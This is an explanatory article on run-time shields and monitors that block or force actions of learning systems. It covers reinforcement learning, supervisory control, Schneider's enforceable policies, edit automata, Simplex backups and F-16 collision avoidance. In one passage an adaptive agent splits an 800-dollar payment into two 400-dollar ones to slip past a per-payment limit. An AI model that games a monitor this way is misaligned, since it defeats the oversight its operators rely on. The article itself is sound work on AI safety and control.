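# Run-time shields for learning systems: blocking or forcing actions before a predicted failure

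## How a warning becomes an intervention

A run-time shield is a component that sits between a learning system and its environment. It monitors the system, predicts when the next action could lead to a failure, and blocks that action or carries out a different one. Researchers have built shields for drones, cars, robot arms and power grids, and since about 2023 for software agents that run on language models. The ideas go back to the control theory and computer security of the 1980s, though the name "shield" dates from 2015. The two recurring questions in this work are what a shield can guarantee and whether that guarantee still holds when the system keeps learning.

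### Learning by trial and error

Most of the research concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each step in its environment, the agent receives the current state (for a drone, say, its position, speed and battery charge), picks an action, and gets back the next state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes that total as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17.

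The standard model of this arrangement is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a table of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a drone flying among buildings in a southwest wind. When the drone flies north from one cell of the map, it reaches the next cell with probability p, and the wind carries it into a building with probability 1 − p.

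An agent usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities, so it has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. Some of these actions are dangerous. An ordinary learner explores at random and, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, carries out undesired actions many times before it settles on good ones. A large negative reward for crashing does not solve the problem, because the agent receives it only when it crashes, and one crash rarely changes the policy enough. Crashing is harmless in a simulator but can destroy a real drone.

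Krasowski and colleagues list several reasons a penalised agent can still act unsafely after training. For example, the designer may have left a hazard out of the reward function, or the agent may meet states unlike any it trained on. Reward shaping adds penalties or bonuses to the reward, and constrained training adds a second quantity that the policy must keep under a limit. Both methods rely on the agent learning from experience, including unsafe experience. A shield intervenes on each action before the agent carries it out, and it can do so from the first step of training.

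### Reporting and acting

A monitor observes a running system and raises a warning when a failure has occurred or is on its way. A shield is a monitor that can also block the agent's actions or force different ones. With a shield in place, the action the agent chooses (the proposed action) may differ at any step from the action the environment receives (the executed action).

Control engineers use the term "safety filter" for a shield over continuous actions such as steering angles. It usually changes the proposed action as little as safety allows. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes monitoring and intervention as the two functions of every such filter. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides the filter into three parts: a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a mechanism that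 controls when and how the fallback applies. The division is useful because the parts can fail separately. For example, the monitor can miss a danger that the fallback could have prevented, or detect one correctly when no safe action remains.

Interventions come in several kinds.

| Intervention | What becomes of the proposed action | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid | It does not happen, and the agent chooses among the others | A microwave oven will not start with its door open |
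| Replace | A different action, often a similar one, happens instead | A speed limiter turns a full press of the pedal into a lighter one |
| Force | One particular action happens, whatever the agent proposed | A car's automatic emergency braking |
| Hand over | Another controller chooses every action for a while | A driving instructor takes over with a second set of pedals |
| Stop | The system ceases to act | The red button on an escalator |

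*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield for a hot-water tank that both blocks and forces actions. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An agent controls the inflow valve and tries to save energy. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. Each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to reduce wear. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and take the tank past 99. When the level falls too low, the shield forces the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres again, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve can be reopened. Between these limits, the agent can set the valve freely.

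Handing over control requires a simple, trusted backup controller that takes over when the learned policy is about to fail. It also requires a rule for giving control back, or the two controllers may switch back and forth. Stopping is the safest choice for an escalator, but a drone that stops its motors falls, so its stop command has to make it land. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore proposes measuring the time between a stop command and the robot reaching a verified safe state. It also recommends barriers that work independently of the learned policy, such as a mechanical interlock or a separately enforced speed limit.

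A monitor that cannot block or force actions leaves the response to another system or a person. According to *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor for robot arms, a timely warning lets the robot stop, replan, fall back on another strategy or ask a human for help. All of these responses depend on the warning coming early enough.

### Why the warning has to come early

A car with speed v and braking deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 5 m/s², that is 400/10 = 40 metres, so a warning 30 metres from an obstacle comes too late to prevent a collision. Every instrument may still read normal at that point, but even with the brakes fully on, the car will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s. If the sensors and the switch to braking take half a second between them, the car covers another 10 metres before it starts to brake, and the warning has to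 come at 50 metres. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists enough lead time for such delays among the conditions for switching safely.

The shield has to act before failure becomes unavoidable, so it must be able to identify the safe region, which is the set of states from which failure can still be avoided. For the car, ignoring delays, this region includes every distance d and speed v with d ≥ v²/10. That means at least 10 metres at 10 m/s, 40 metres at 20 m/s and 90 metres at 30 m/s. More generally, Hsu and colleagues define a set of states as safe if it contains no failure and if, from any state in the set, some policy can keep the system inside it for ever. A drone that has not yet collided with anything, but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it, is outside every such set.

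With the safe region, the shield can check one step ahead instead of the whole future. Suppose the car's controller acts ten times a second and the car, still at 20 m/s, is 41 metres from the obstacle. If it holds its speed for a tenth of a second, it will be 39 metres away and need 40 metres to stop, so the shield forbids that. If it brakes, it will be about 39.0 metres away at 19.5 m/s and need only 38.0 metres, so the shield allows braking, and will allow it again from the new state. Because the shield forbids every other action at 41 metres, it in effect forces the car to brake.

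Researchers who work on shields usually call the largest safe region the winning region, because they find it by treating the environment as an opponent in a game. A shield that used the whole region would need to override only the actions that would leave it, so the agent could still take every safe action. Hsu and colleagues write that nobody can tractably compute such a shield for most robots of practical interest. Shields in practice use a smaller region or an approximation, and researchers have worked on methods for finding one since the 1990s.

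When there is no formula like the car's, a monitor can learn to predict failures. Liu and colleagues' monitor first learns to score a robot's camera images by how much they resemble a run that is going to fail. A second network takes the current image and the next few movements the policy proposes, and predicts the first network's output after those movements. The proposed movements matter because one action can lead to recovery and another to a dropped object, even when both start from the same image. In simulated tests with a robot policy called OpenVLA, the image score alone gave its first alarm on average 45% of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100%. Adding the prediction reduced that average to 33%.

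### False alarms and missed alarms

A prediction error can cause a false alarm, which blocks or warns against a safe action, or a missed alarm, which lets an unsafe action through. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) define the rates of both errors for a system that warns drivers. The missed-alarm rate is the probability of no warning given that the situation is dangerous, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of a warning given that it is safe. Always warning brings the missed-alarm rate to zero but raises the false-alarm rate to one, and never warning does the reverse.

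A threshold lies between these extremes, and moving it trades missed dangers for false alarms. From 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres to stop on a dry road, where it brakes at 5 m/s², and 50 metres on a wet one, where it manages perhaps 4 m/s². Suppose the monitor measures distance and speed but not whether the road is wet. A car 45 metres from the obstacle can stop in time on a dry road but not on a wet one, and the monitor receives the same numbers in both cases. A threshold of 40 metres misses the danger on wet roads, one of 50 metres raises false alarms on dry roads, and any setting in between produces some of each. Luo and colleagues make the general point that the overlap between the scores of safe and dangerous situations limits the trade-off any threshold can achieve, however much data the designer has. Improving it requires a better score, which in this case means adding a sensor that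 detects a wet road.

A designer can therefore choose the rate of false alarms or the rate of missed alarms, but the data then determine the other. The robot monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) sets its threshold so that a small, fixed share of successful runs raises a false alarm. It also waits until the score has stayed high for several frames, so that one noisy frame does not count as a failure. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the user instead sets the highest acceptable rate of missed alarms, and a stricter limit can cause more false alarms.

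A monitor that combines two scores can raise an alarm when either crosses its threshold or only when both do. FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), has one score for unfamiliar camera images and one for uncertainty in the policy's actions. When both had to cross their thresholds, it still predicted 91% of failures and raised far fewer false alarms than when either was enough. The looser rule caught more failures, and caught them earlier, which may be worth the extra false alarms where people could get hurt. How early a monitor raises its alarm also has to be measured separately from its accuracy. In the OpenVLA tests of Liu and colleagues, FIPER sorted failed runs from successful ones more accurately than their own monitor did (0.81 against 0.77, averaging the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone). But its first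 alarm came on average 81% of the way through a failed run, against 33% for theirs. FIPER is therefore better for reviewing the day's recordings but may well be worse for a shield, which has to act before the failure.

A false alarm does more harm once the monitor can act. Luo and colleagues can treat an unnecessary warning as perhaps only an inconvenience, since the driver can ignore it, but an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway is itself dangerous. Milder excesses of caution make a system useless. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe enough gap to merge into moderately busy traffic. In the extreme case, a robot never moves at all. A shield that leaves the agent many of its choices is called permissive, and most of the effort in designing shields goes into making them more permissive without letting dangerous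 actions through.

Shields built on formal proof may block safe actions but never pass unsafe ones, provided the model behind the proof covers everything the real system can do. In the scheme of Krasowski and colleagues, for example, an action passes only if a calculation has verified it as safe. Monitors trained on examples make both kinds of error, and a statistical bound on their alarms is weaker than a proof of safety. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* notes that such a bound applies to the monitor's score and does not by itself show that the whole system is safe when conditions change.

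### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, a technique also known as action masking. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced both arrangements for reinforcement learning.

When the car is at 42.5 metres and travelling at 20 m/s, holding speed for a tenth of a second is safe, but accelerating at 3 m/s² is not. Suppose the policy gives accelerating a probability of 0.5, holding speed 0.3 and braking 0.2. A pre-shield removes accelerating and rescales the other two probabilities, so the car holds its speed with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4. A post-shield lets the agent draw from all three actions. If it replaces accelerating with the nearest safe action, holding speed, the car holds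 its speed with probability 0.8 and brakes with probability 0.2. Both shields keep the car safe, but it behaves differently under each, so the agent collects different experience to learn from.

A pre-shield has to find all the safe actions at every step before the agent can move, which is awkward when actions are continuous and therefore infinite in number. It also needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of safe actions, though several standard algorithms now have versions that do. A post-shield only has to check the proposed action and have one safe substitute ready. It can be used with a policy that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. In a refinement by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent submits a ranking of actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

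*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared pre-shielding with post-shielding on control problems that included a cruise control and an oil pump, and the pre-shielded agents did better. But the pre-shield was active throughout training, while the post-shield was added only afterwards, to correct a policy learned without it. When the shield was introduced may therefore matter as much to the result as its position, because an agent that trains with a shield can adapt to it, in ways researchers have studied since 2016.

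## What a run-time monitor can enforce at all (from 1987)

The theory of what a monitor can enforce began with systems that do not learn, such as factories and communication networks. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) models such a system as a source of events, such as a machine starting, finishing a part or breaking down. A second component, the supervisor, watches the events and decides after each one which may come next. It can disable controllable events, such as a machine starting, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. The supervisor is in effect a pre-shield that can block events but cannot force them, because the system itself produces the next event from those still enabled.

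Two years later, Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* described a factory in which two machines feed parts into a buffer and a third takes them out. A supervisor must keep the buffer from overflowing. It can stop a feeder from starting, but it cannot control whether a feeder already at work finishes and passes its part to the buffer or breaks down and discards it.

Suppose the buffer has two slots and holds one part, and both feeders are idle. The correct rule is to forbid a start whenever the number of free slots equals the number of feeders at work. Once the first feeder has started, one slot is free and one feeder is at work, so the second must wait. If the first breaks down, either may start again after repair. The more obvious rule, forbidding starts only when the buffer is full, would let both feeders start because one slot is free. If both then finished before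 the third machine took a part out, the buffer would overflow, and by then the supervisor would have nothing left to disable.

The general condition behind this rule is called controllability. A specification is controllable if, whenever it permits a sequence of events, it also permits that sequence followed by any uncontrollable event that could come next. In symbols, K is controllable if KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K, where L is the set of sequences the system can produce, K is the set of permitted sequences together with all their beginnings, and Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. "At most two parts in the buffer" is not controllable, because it permits a full buffer while a feeder is still working, and the feeder may finish and add a third part.

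When a specification fails, the designer can compute the largest part of it that passes. The designer removes every sequence that an uncontrollable event could turn into a violation, then every sequence that an uncontrollable event could turn into one of those already removed, and repeats this until there are no more to remove. In the factory, this leads back to the moment when a feeder starts, which the supervisor can prevent. The remaining sequences correspond to the braking car's safe region, and a supervisor that keeps the system within them interferes as little as possible. Sometimes no sequences remain, in which case no supervisor can keep the system within the specification.

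If the system has m states and the specification n, the calculation takes at most mn rounds, but m grows exponentially with the number of machines. When Ramadge and Wonham added rules about the order of repairs to their three-machine factory, the single supervisor for all the rules had 96 states and 302 transitions. A few small supervisors, one for each rule, gave the same control.

A supervisor that disabled every start would also prevent overflow, but the factory would produce nothing. Ramadge and Wonham therefore require that the system always remain able to complete its task. This does not guarantee completion, because the supervisor cannot make an idle machine start. Golaszewski and Ramadge later extended the model in *Control of Discrete Event Processes with Forced Events* to let supervisors force such events.

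### Safety and liveness

"The buffer never overflows" is a safety property, meaning that something bad must never happen. Any run that violates it does so at a definite point, and no later event can undo the violation. "Every customer who pays is eventually served" is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. However long a customer has waited, they may still be served at the next step, so no finite record of events can show a violation.

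Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Every customer is served within ten minutes" is a safety property because once a customer has waited eleven minutes without service, nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

### Monitors that can only halt

*Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, showed why the distinction matters for enforcement. It considered monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a monitor has access to what the program has done but not to what it might do next. Schneider argued in three steps that it can enforce only safety properties.

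1. The monitor judges each run on its own, so it cannot enforce a policy that depends on comparing runs. Whether a program leaks a secret, for example, depends on whether its output would have differed had the secret been different.
2. The program may stop at any moment. The monitor therefore cannot let an unacceptable record pass in the hope that a later event will put it right. It has to reject every continuation of that record too.
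3. If the monitor rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. Every forbidden run, even an endless one, must therefore have a finite beginning that is already unacceptable.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property by definition. Schneider gives an example of a policy that does not meet them, which is that a customer who pays must be served. A monitor can stop a seller who has taken the money from doing anything except serving the customer, but the seller may do nothing.

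The monitor can be very simple. To enforce "send no message after reading a file", it needs two states, one for before the program reads its first file and one for after. In the second state, it halts the program at any attempt to send. Recognising the events is the hard part. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some of them deep in the system, and the designer has to find them all. The program must also be unable to tamper with the monitor.

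There are also safety properties that such a monitor cannot enforce. One is "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer", because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, the passage of time is an uncontrollable event. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

### Monitors that can edit

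*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gave the monitor more powers. It can suppress a single event and let the program continue, or insert events of its own. A monitor that can do both is an edit automaton. To enforce a property, it must be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the property, and transparent, meaning that a run which already obeys the property keeps its meaning. Without transparency, a monitor could enforce anything by outputting the same harmless events whatever the program did.

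The new powers add nothing if the program may produce any sequence of events and the monitor must work in lockstep, passing on each event of a valid run before it considers the next. An edit automaton then enforces exactly the safety properties. If a record is unacceptable now but one more event would make it acceptable, the monitor has to alter it, because the program might stop there. But if the program was about to produce the missing event, the monitor has tampered with a valid run.

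An edit automaton that may delay events gets around this. It can enforce any property of finite runs by withholding events until the sequence so far is acceptable, then releasing them all at once. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them. When a customer takes three apples, the monitor withholds that event until the payment arrives, then releases both together. If no payment arrives, the monitor never releases the event, so an outside observer sees no apples taken.

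This works for database entries but not for steering commands, which are useless if they arrive late. Ligatti and colleagues recommend the lockstep standard for programs that need the result of one action before choosing the next, as most learning agents do. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a similar limit for software agents whose actions cannot be undone. One example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation appears. A monitor that has to decide before each action cannot enforce it, because the confirmation may never come if the monitor allows the payment, and blocking the payment may spoil a run that would have complied. Letting the monitor substitute a different action does not enlarge the set of rules it can enforce.

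Ligatti and colleagues' 2003 analysis covers only runs that end. *What can you verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) also covers runs that never end, and classifies properties by how many beginnings of a valid run are themselves acceptable. The examples here concern a server that grants or refuses requests.

| Class | Acceptable beginnings of a valid endless run | Example | Enforceable by holding events back? |
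|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | All | The server never grants what nobody requested | Yes |
| Guarantee | At least one | The server grants some request | Yes |
| Response | Infinitely many | The server grants requests again and again, without end | Yes |
| Persistence | All but finitely many | From some point on, the server never refuses | Not in general |

Falcone and colleagues show that this kind of enforcement works for exactly the response properties, which include the safety and guarantee properties. In the persistence example, which lies beyond that limit, a monitor cannot determine whether a given refusal is the last. If it releases each refusal once a grant has followed, a server that keeps refusing occasionally will produce endless refusals in the output. If it suppresses refusals permanently, it alters valid runs that contain only a few.

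"Enforceable" has a weak meaning in this table. When the server stops granting requests, the monitor withholds everything after the last grant so that the visible record ends acceptably, but it does not produce another grant. Such enforcement is of little use for a robot that must eventually deliver a parcel, because it does not make the delivery happen.

### Forcing an action too early

A monitor that can force actions could make the robot deliver, but it is hard to decide when it should. After a hundred steps without a delivery, the robot has violated nothing, and it may be about to deliver by a better route than the monitor's. If the monitor forces the delivery now, it may interrupt a run that would have complied. If it waits, the same argument applies at every later step, and the parcel may never arrive. Shields that enforce liveness for learned policies therefore need some further choice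 about when to intervene. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses an adjustable setting for how strongly the shield intervenes.

A monitor can safely insert an action early if repeating that action is harmless. In another example from Ligatti and colleagues, passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket, before or after boarding. If a passenger is about to board without having shown a ticket, the monitor inserts that action first. Showing the ticket again later does no harm, whereas a second delivery or payment would.

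Knowledge of the system can also show when a program has had its last chance to obey a rule. Suppose every run of a program acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and then releases it, and the rule requires at least one use. The monitor can wait until the program tries to release the resource and, if there has been no use, insert one before the release. This is not too early, because no run contains a use after the release.

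### Prediction from a model of the system

Schneider had noted that information about future steps would make a monitor more powerful, but left open how much more. Ligatti and colleagues gave part of the answer by studying programs that can produce only certain runs. Suppose a rule requires a program to close every file it opens, and someone has already inserted a closing command at every exit. The record "file opened" is unacceptable, but a monitor given this information can let the event through at once because the closing will follow. They prove that this works for a monitor that can only halt exactly when the monitor can determine, for each unacceptable record, either that the program will certainly repair it or that the program never can. Halting is not enough if some continuations repair the record and others do not.

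Pinisetty and colleagues developed predictive enforcement in 2017. As Ray describes it, their monitor acts before the run is complete, without buffering. It can release an event as soon as the model shows that the later events it would otherwise wait for must come. Pinisetty also co-wrote *Prompt Runtime Enforcement*, a 2025 conference paper on timely enforcement by Anand, Germerie Guizouarn and colleagues.

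Prediction can also lead a monitor to intervene earlier. A controller that exchanges signals with its surroundings at every tick of a clock can neither halt nor delay its signals, so its monitor needs an acceptable output at every tick. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) gives a condition that a safety property must meet for such a monitor to exist. The monitor must avoid dead ends, which are points that the system can reach without breaking the rule but from which every next event breaks it. The factory's equivalent is a full buffer with a feeder still working, since the feeder may finish at any moment. Ramadge and Wonham's solution also applies here. A stricter rule keeps the system away from the dead end while the monitor still has a choice.

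### A program that does not react

All these results assume that the monitor's interventions do not change how the monitored system behaves. A supervised factory does what it would have done without the supervisor, except for the events the supervisor disables. An edit automaton receives a sequence of events that does not depend on what it did to earlier events. This assumption is reasonable for a lathe or an ordinary computer program, but a learning agent may change its behaviour because the monitor has intervened.

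Suppose a monitor blocks any single payment above 500 dollars, and an agent wants to pay 800. In recordings made without the monitor, the agent makes one payment of 800, which the monitor would have blocked. With the monitor in place, the agent may learn to make two payments of 400, which the rule allows. Ray makes the general point that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, we can't always predict its behavior from recordings made without blocking.

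The monitor still enforces its rule exactly, because the proof covers every possible sequence of proposals, including those a learner produces in reaction to the monitor. To stop the split payments, the designer would need a different rule, such as a daily limit on total payments to each recipient. Predictive enforcement is more vulnerable to learning because it relies on knowing which runs the program can produce, and an agent that adapts to the monitor may produce new ones.

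## Switching to a trusted backup controller (from the 1990s)

A monitor can work without information about the program it watches if it can switch to a second program. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues used this idea to build the Simplex architecture, which was meant to make upgrades safe. Factories and armed forces were keeping outdated computers in service because a fault in new software could halt production or cause a disaster. With Simplex, the new software runs the system while a simpler program stands ready to take over.

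Simplex has three parts. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The backup controller is simple enough to verify, though it may perform poorly. The decision module, which the designer also has to verify, selects which controller acts at each step. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms into a system with the safety of one and the features of the other.

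Sha illustrated the idea with a sorting program. A fast but unverified routine sorts a list, and the system checks the result before using it. If the result is wrong, a slow routine with a proof of correctness sorts the list again, so the output is correct whatever the fast routine does. In a car, the check has to happen before a steering command is carried out, because a wrong command does damage immediately. The decision module therefore has to predict where the command will lead.

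### When to switch

A backup controller's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can keep the system safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the largest set R that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves under the backup's control. If a state s is in R, so is the next state f(s, β(s)), where β(s) is the backup's action in s. R can be smaller than the safe region, because a better controller might avoid a failure that the backup cannot.

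An action a is unrecoverable if f(s, a) lies outside R, and the decision module must switch to the backup before the advanced controller carries out such an action. If the module cannot predict the advanced controller's next action, it must allow for the worst possible one. The advanced controller can then stay in charge as long as the backup could still keep the system safe after one more control period under that action.

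The car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s². If the decision module checks every half second and the advanced controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² between checks, the car can cover up to 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s before the next check. From that speed it needs 21²/10 = 44.1 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch to the brakes when the gap to the obstacle falls to 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres.

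More than 14 of those metres are a margin for what might happen between two checks. A designer can reduce this margin by checking more often. With a check every tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 42.8 metres. The module can also simulate the action that the advanced controller proposes, instead of assuming the worst case. If the controller proposes holding speed for half a second, the car needs only 10 + 40 = 50 metres, so at 52 metres this module would let it continue, while the worst-case rule would brake.

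These calculations rely on only one fact about the advanced controller, its acceleration limit. The car will still stop in time if that controller is badly written, broken or halfway through its training. Simplex is attractive for a system that keeps learning mainly because a change in the policy does not require a new proof.

### Overriding a fighter pilot

The F-16 fighter provides field evidence that forced manoeuvres can work, although its system overrides a human pilot rather than a learned policy. Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the US Air Force and NASA to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground when they lose their bearings or faint under high acceleration. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

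According to Air Force Magazine, the F-16 had received six different warning systems, but its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Pilots who had lost consciousness could not respond to a warning, and others often ignored or switched off systems that warned them too early.

Auto GCAS carries a digital map of the terrain, which the pilot loads before take-off. It uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the map and builds a profile of the highest points ahead. It also continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. When that path is about to touch the profile, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot. In Simplex terms, the pull-up is the backup controller, and the calculated path shows whether the aircraft is still in its recoverable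 region.

The system waits until the last moment because its designers put avoiding interference above avoiding collisions. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, avoid the collision. To find out what pilots would consider interference, the developers had them fly towards terrain at many angles, pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rate their anxiety then. Air Force Magazine reports that pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The system acts when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. A pilot who is awake and aware of the ground will nearly always have pulled up by then, so waiting also helps to distinguish pilots in trouble from pilots who are flying low.

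This timing kept nuisance activations rare enough for pilots to accept the system. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. The test programme that ended in 2010 recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. Military users should still expect some unnecessary activations because of technical limits and the demands of combat missions, according to LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*. Their project team included people who had tested the system on F-16s and F-35s.

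By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) attributes the count to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, who gave it at a conference when she announced that Israel would install the system. Lockheed Martin's page has the same numbers but still lists installations for 2020 as planned, so the count may be several years old and the true total higher. Before the system entered service, testers at Edwards Air Force Base projected that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16.

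Calling an event a save means judging what would otherwise have happened, but some cases leave little doubt. In one, a student pilot had fainted and the aircraft was heading for the ground when the system rolled it level. The pilot regained consciousness during the pull-up and pulled harder. The US Navy plans to begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026).

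The evidence applies only partly to learned policies. Most pilots will rarely or never experience a real activation, whereas a policy in training may trigger its shield thousands of times and adapt to it. Pilots might adapt too, and Lyons and colleagues warn that those who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively, perhaps using the arrows that show how close it is to activating as a guide to how low they can fly. Pilots can also override the system or switch it off, which designers would not normally allow a learned policy to do.

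In another F-16 project, the human is the backup instead of the software. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the first flight of a jet that an AI agent can control. A pilot on board can take over with a switch.

### Handing control back to a learner

In the original Simplex scheme, the backup stayed in control after a switch until someone re-enabled the advanced controller by hand. A factory may be able to wait for that, but a rover on its way to a target would be stranded. Neural Simplex, by Phan and colleagues, uses a neural network as the advanced controller. It retrains the network while the backup is in control, then switches back automatically.

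To prevent constant switching, the condition for returning control has to be stricter than the absence of danger. Phan and colleagues tested a small simulated rover. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres (0.2 to brake, 0.2 as a safety distance and 0.01 for blind spots between the sensors). The backup stops the rover, turns it to a safe heading and drives it until the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, stopping and turning again if the rover gets too close to an obstacle on the way. The network then regains control. For other systems, the decision module simulates the network for several steps and returns control only if no new switch would occur.

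While the backup drives, the network keeps proposing actions. The rover does not carry them out, but a simulator predicts where each would have led, and the network trains on the result. The network loses 20,000 points for an unrecoverable action and gains 10,000 for reaching the target. For any other step, it loses slightly more points the farther the rover is from the target.

The rover made 10,000 runs, and the backup stepped in during 456 of them, producing about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues compared the network before and after retraining on 1,000 new starting positions, without the backup. The number of runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, perhaps because retraining concentrates on the situations the rover actually gets into. The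 obstacles never moved, so the figures measure improvement only in a familiar layout. The rover also still needed its backup, since 8 of the 1,000 runs included an unrecoverable action.

A second test concerned an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar dangerously, and a dose can't be taken back. The backup can only turn off the pump, so the decision module has to switch before an excessive dose. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the first network, which proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward. The backup had intervened in 250 of the first 400 training runs and in none of the next 9,600.

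When the network is retrained, it can learn from either its own rejected proposal or the backup's substitute. In an inverted pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues trained some policies on the substitutes and others on their own rejected proposals with a penalty attached. The policies trained on substitutes had no examples of what to avoid, and they proposed an unrecoverable action in every one of 1,000 test runs, on average after about 15 of 500 steps. The policies trained on penalized proposals never proposed an unrecoverable action.

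*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) nevertheless recommends learning from the backup's actions, because this takes fewer resources and requires no simulator. The two findings may be compatible. The pendulum policies were trained from scratch, while the 2022 method retrains a controller that has already been trained and reuses its original training examples, which could contain many mistakes.

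### Simulating the backup before every action

A short formula gives the recoverable region for the car and the rover, but not for a walking robot among unfamiliar obstacles. Computing that robot's region in advance can take time that grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the robot and its surroundings. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) tests only the state that the robot is about to enter, which avoids computing the whole region.

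1. The learned policy proposes an action, and the shield simulates it for one step.
2. From the resulting state, the shield simulates the backup for up to N steps.
3. If the backup reaches a state where it can remain safe for ever, without passing through an unsafe one, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup acts.

Auto GCAS makes much the same test when it calculates its recovery path. Bastani adds a general method and a proof by induction that the robot never enters an unsafe state. The robot starts in a state where the backup can keep it safe. Whenever the shield accepts an action, the simulation has shown that the backup can recover from the next state. If the shield rejects the action, the backup takes the first step of a recovery that an earlier simulation confirmed, and the rest of that recovery remains available.

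Bastani builds the backup from two policies. A recovery policy brings the robot to a safe equilibrium, a state in which it can stay indefinitely, such as standing upright for a walking robot or hovering for a small drone. An equilibrium policy then keeps it there. The recovery policy can itself be a neural network trained by trial and error, because the shield relies on a recovery only after simulating it to the end. If the simulated recovery does not reach a safe equilibrium, the shield rejects the proposed action. If the computer runs out of time for the simulation, it can treat the state as unrecoverable, which may reduce performance but not safety.

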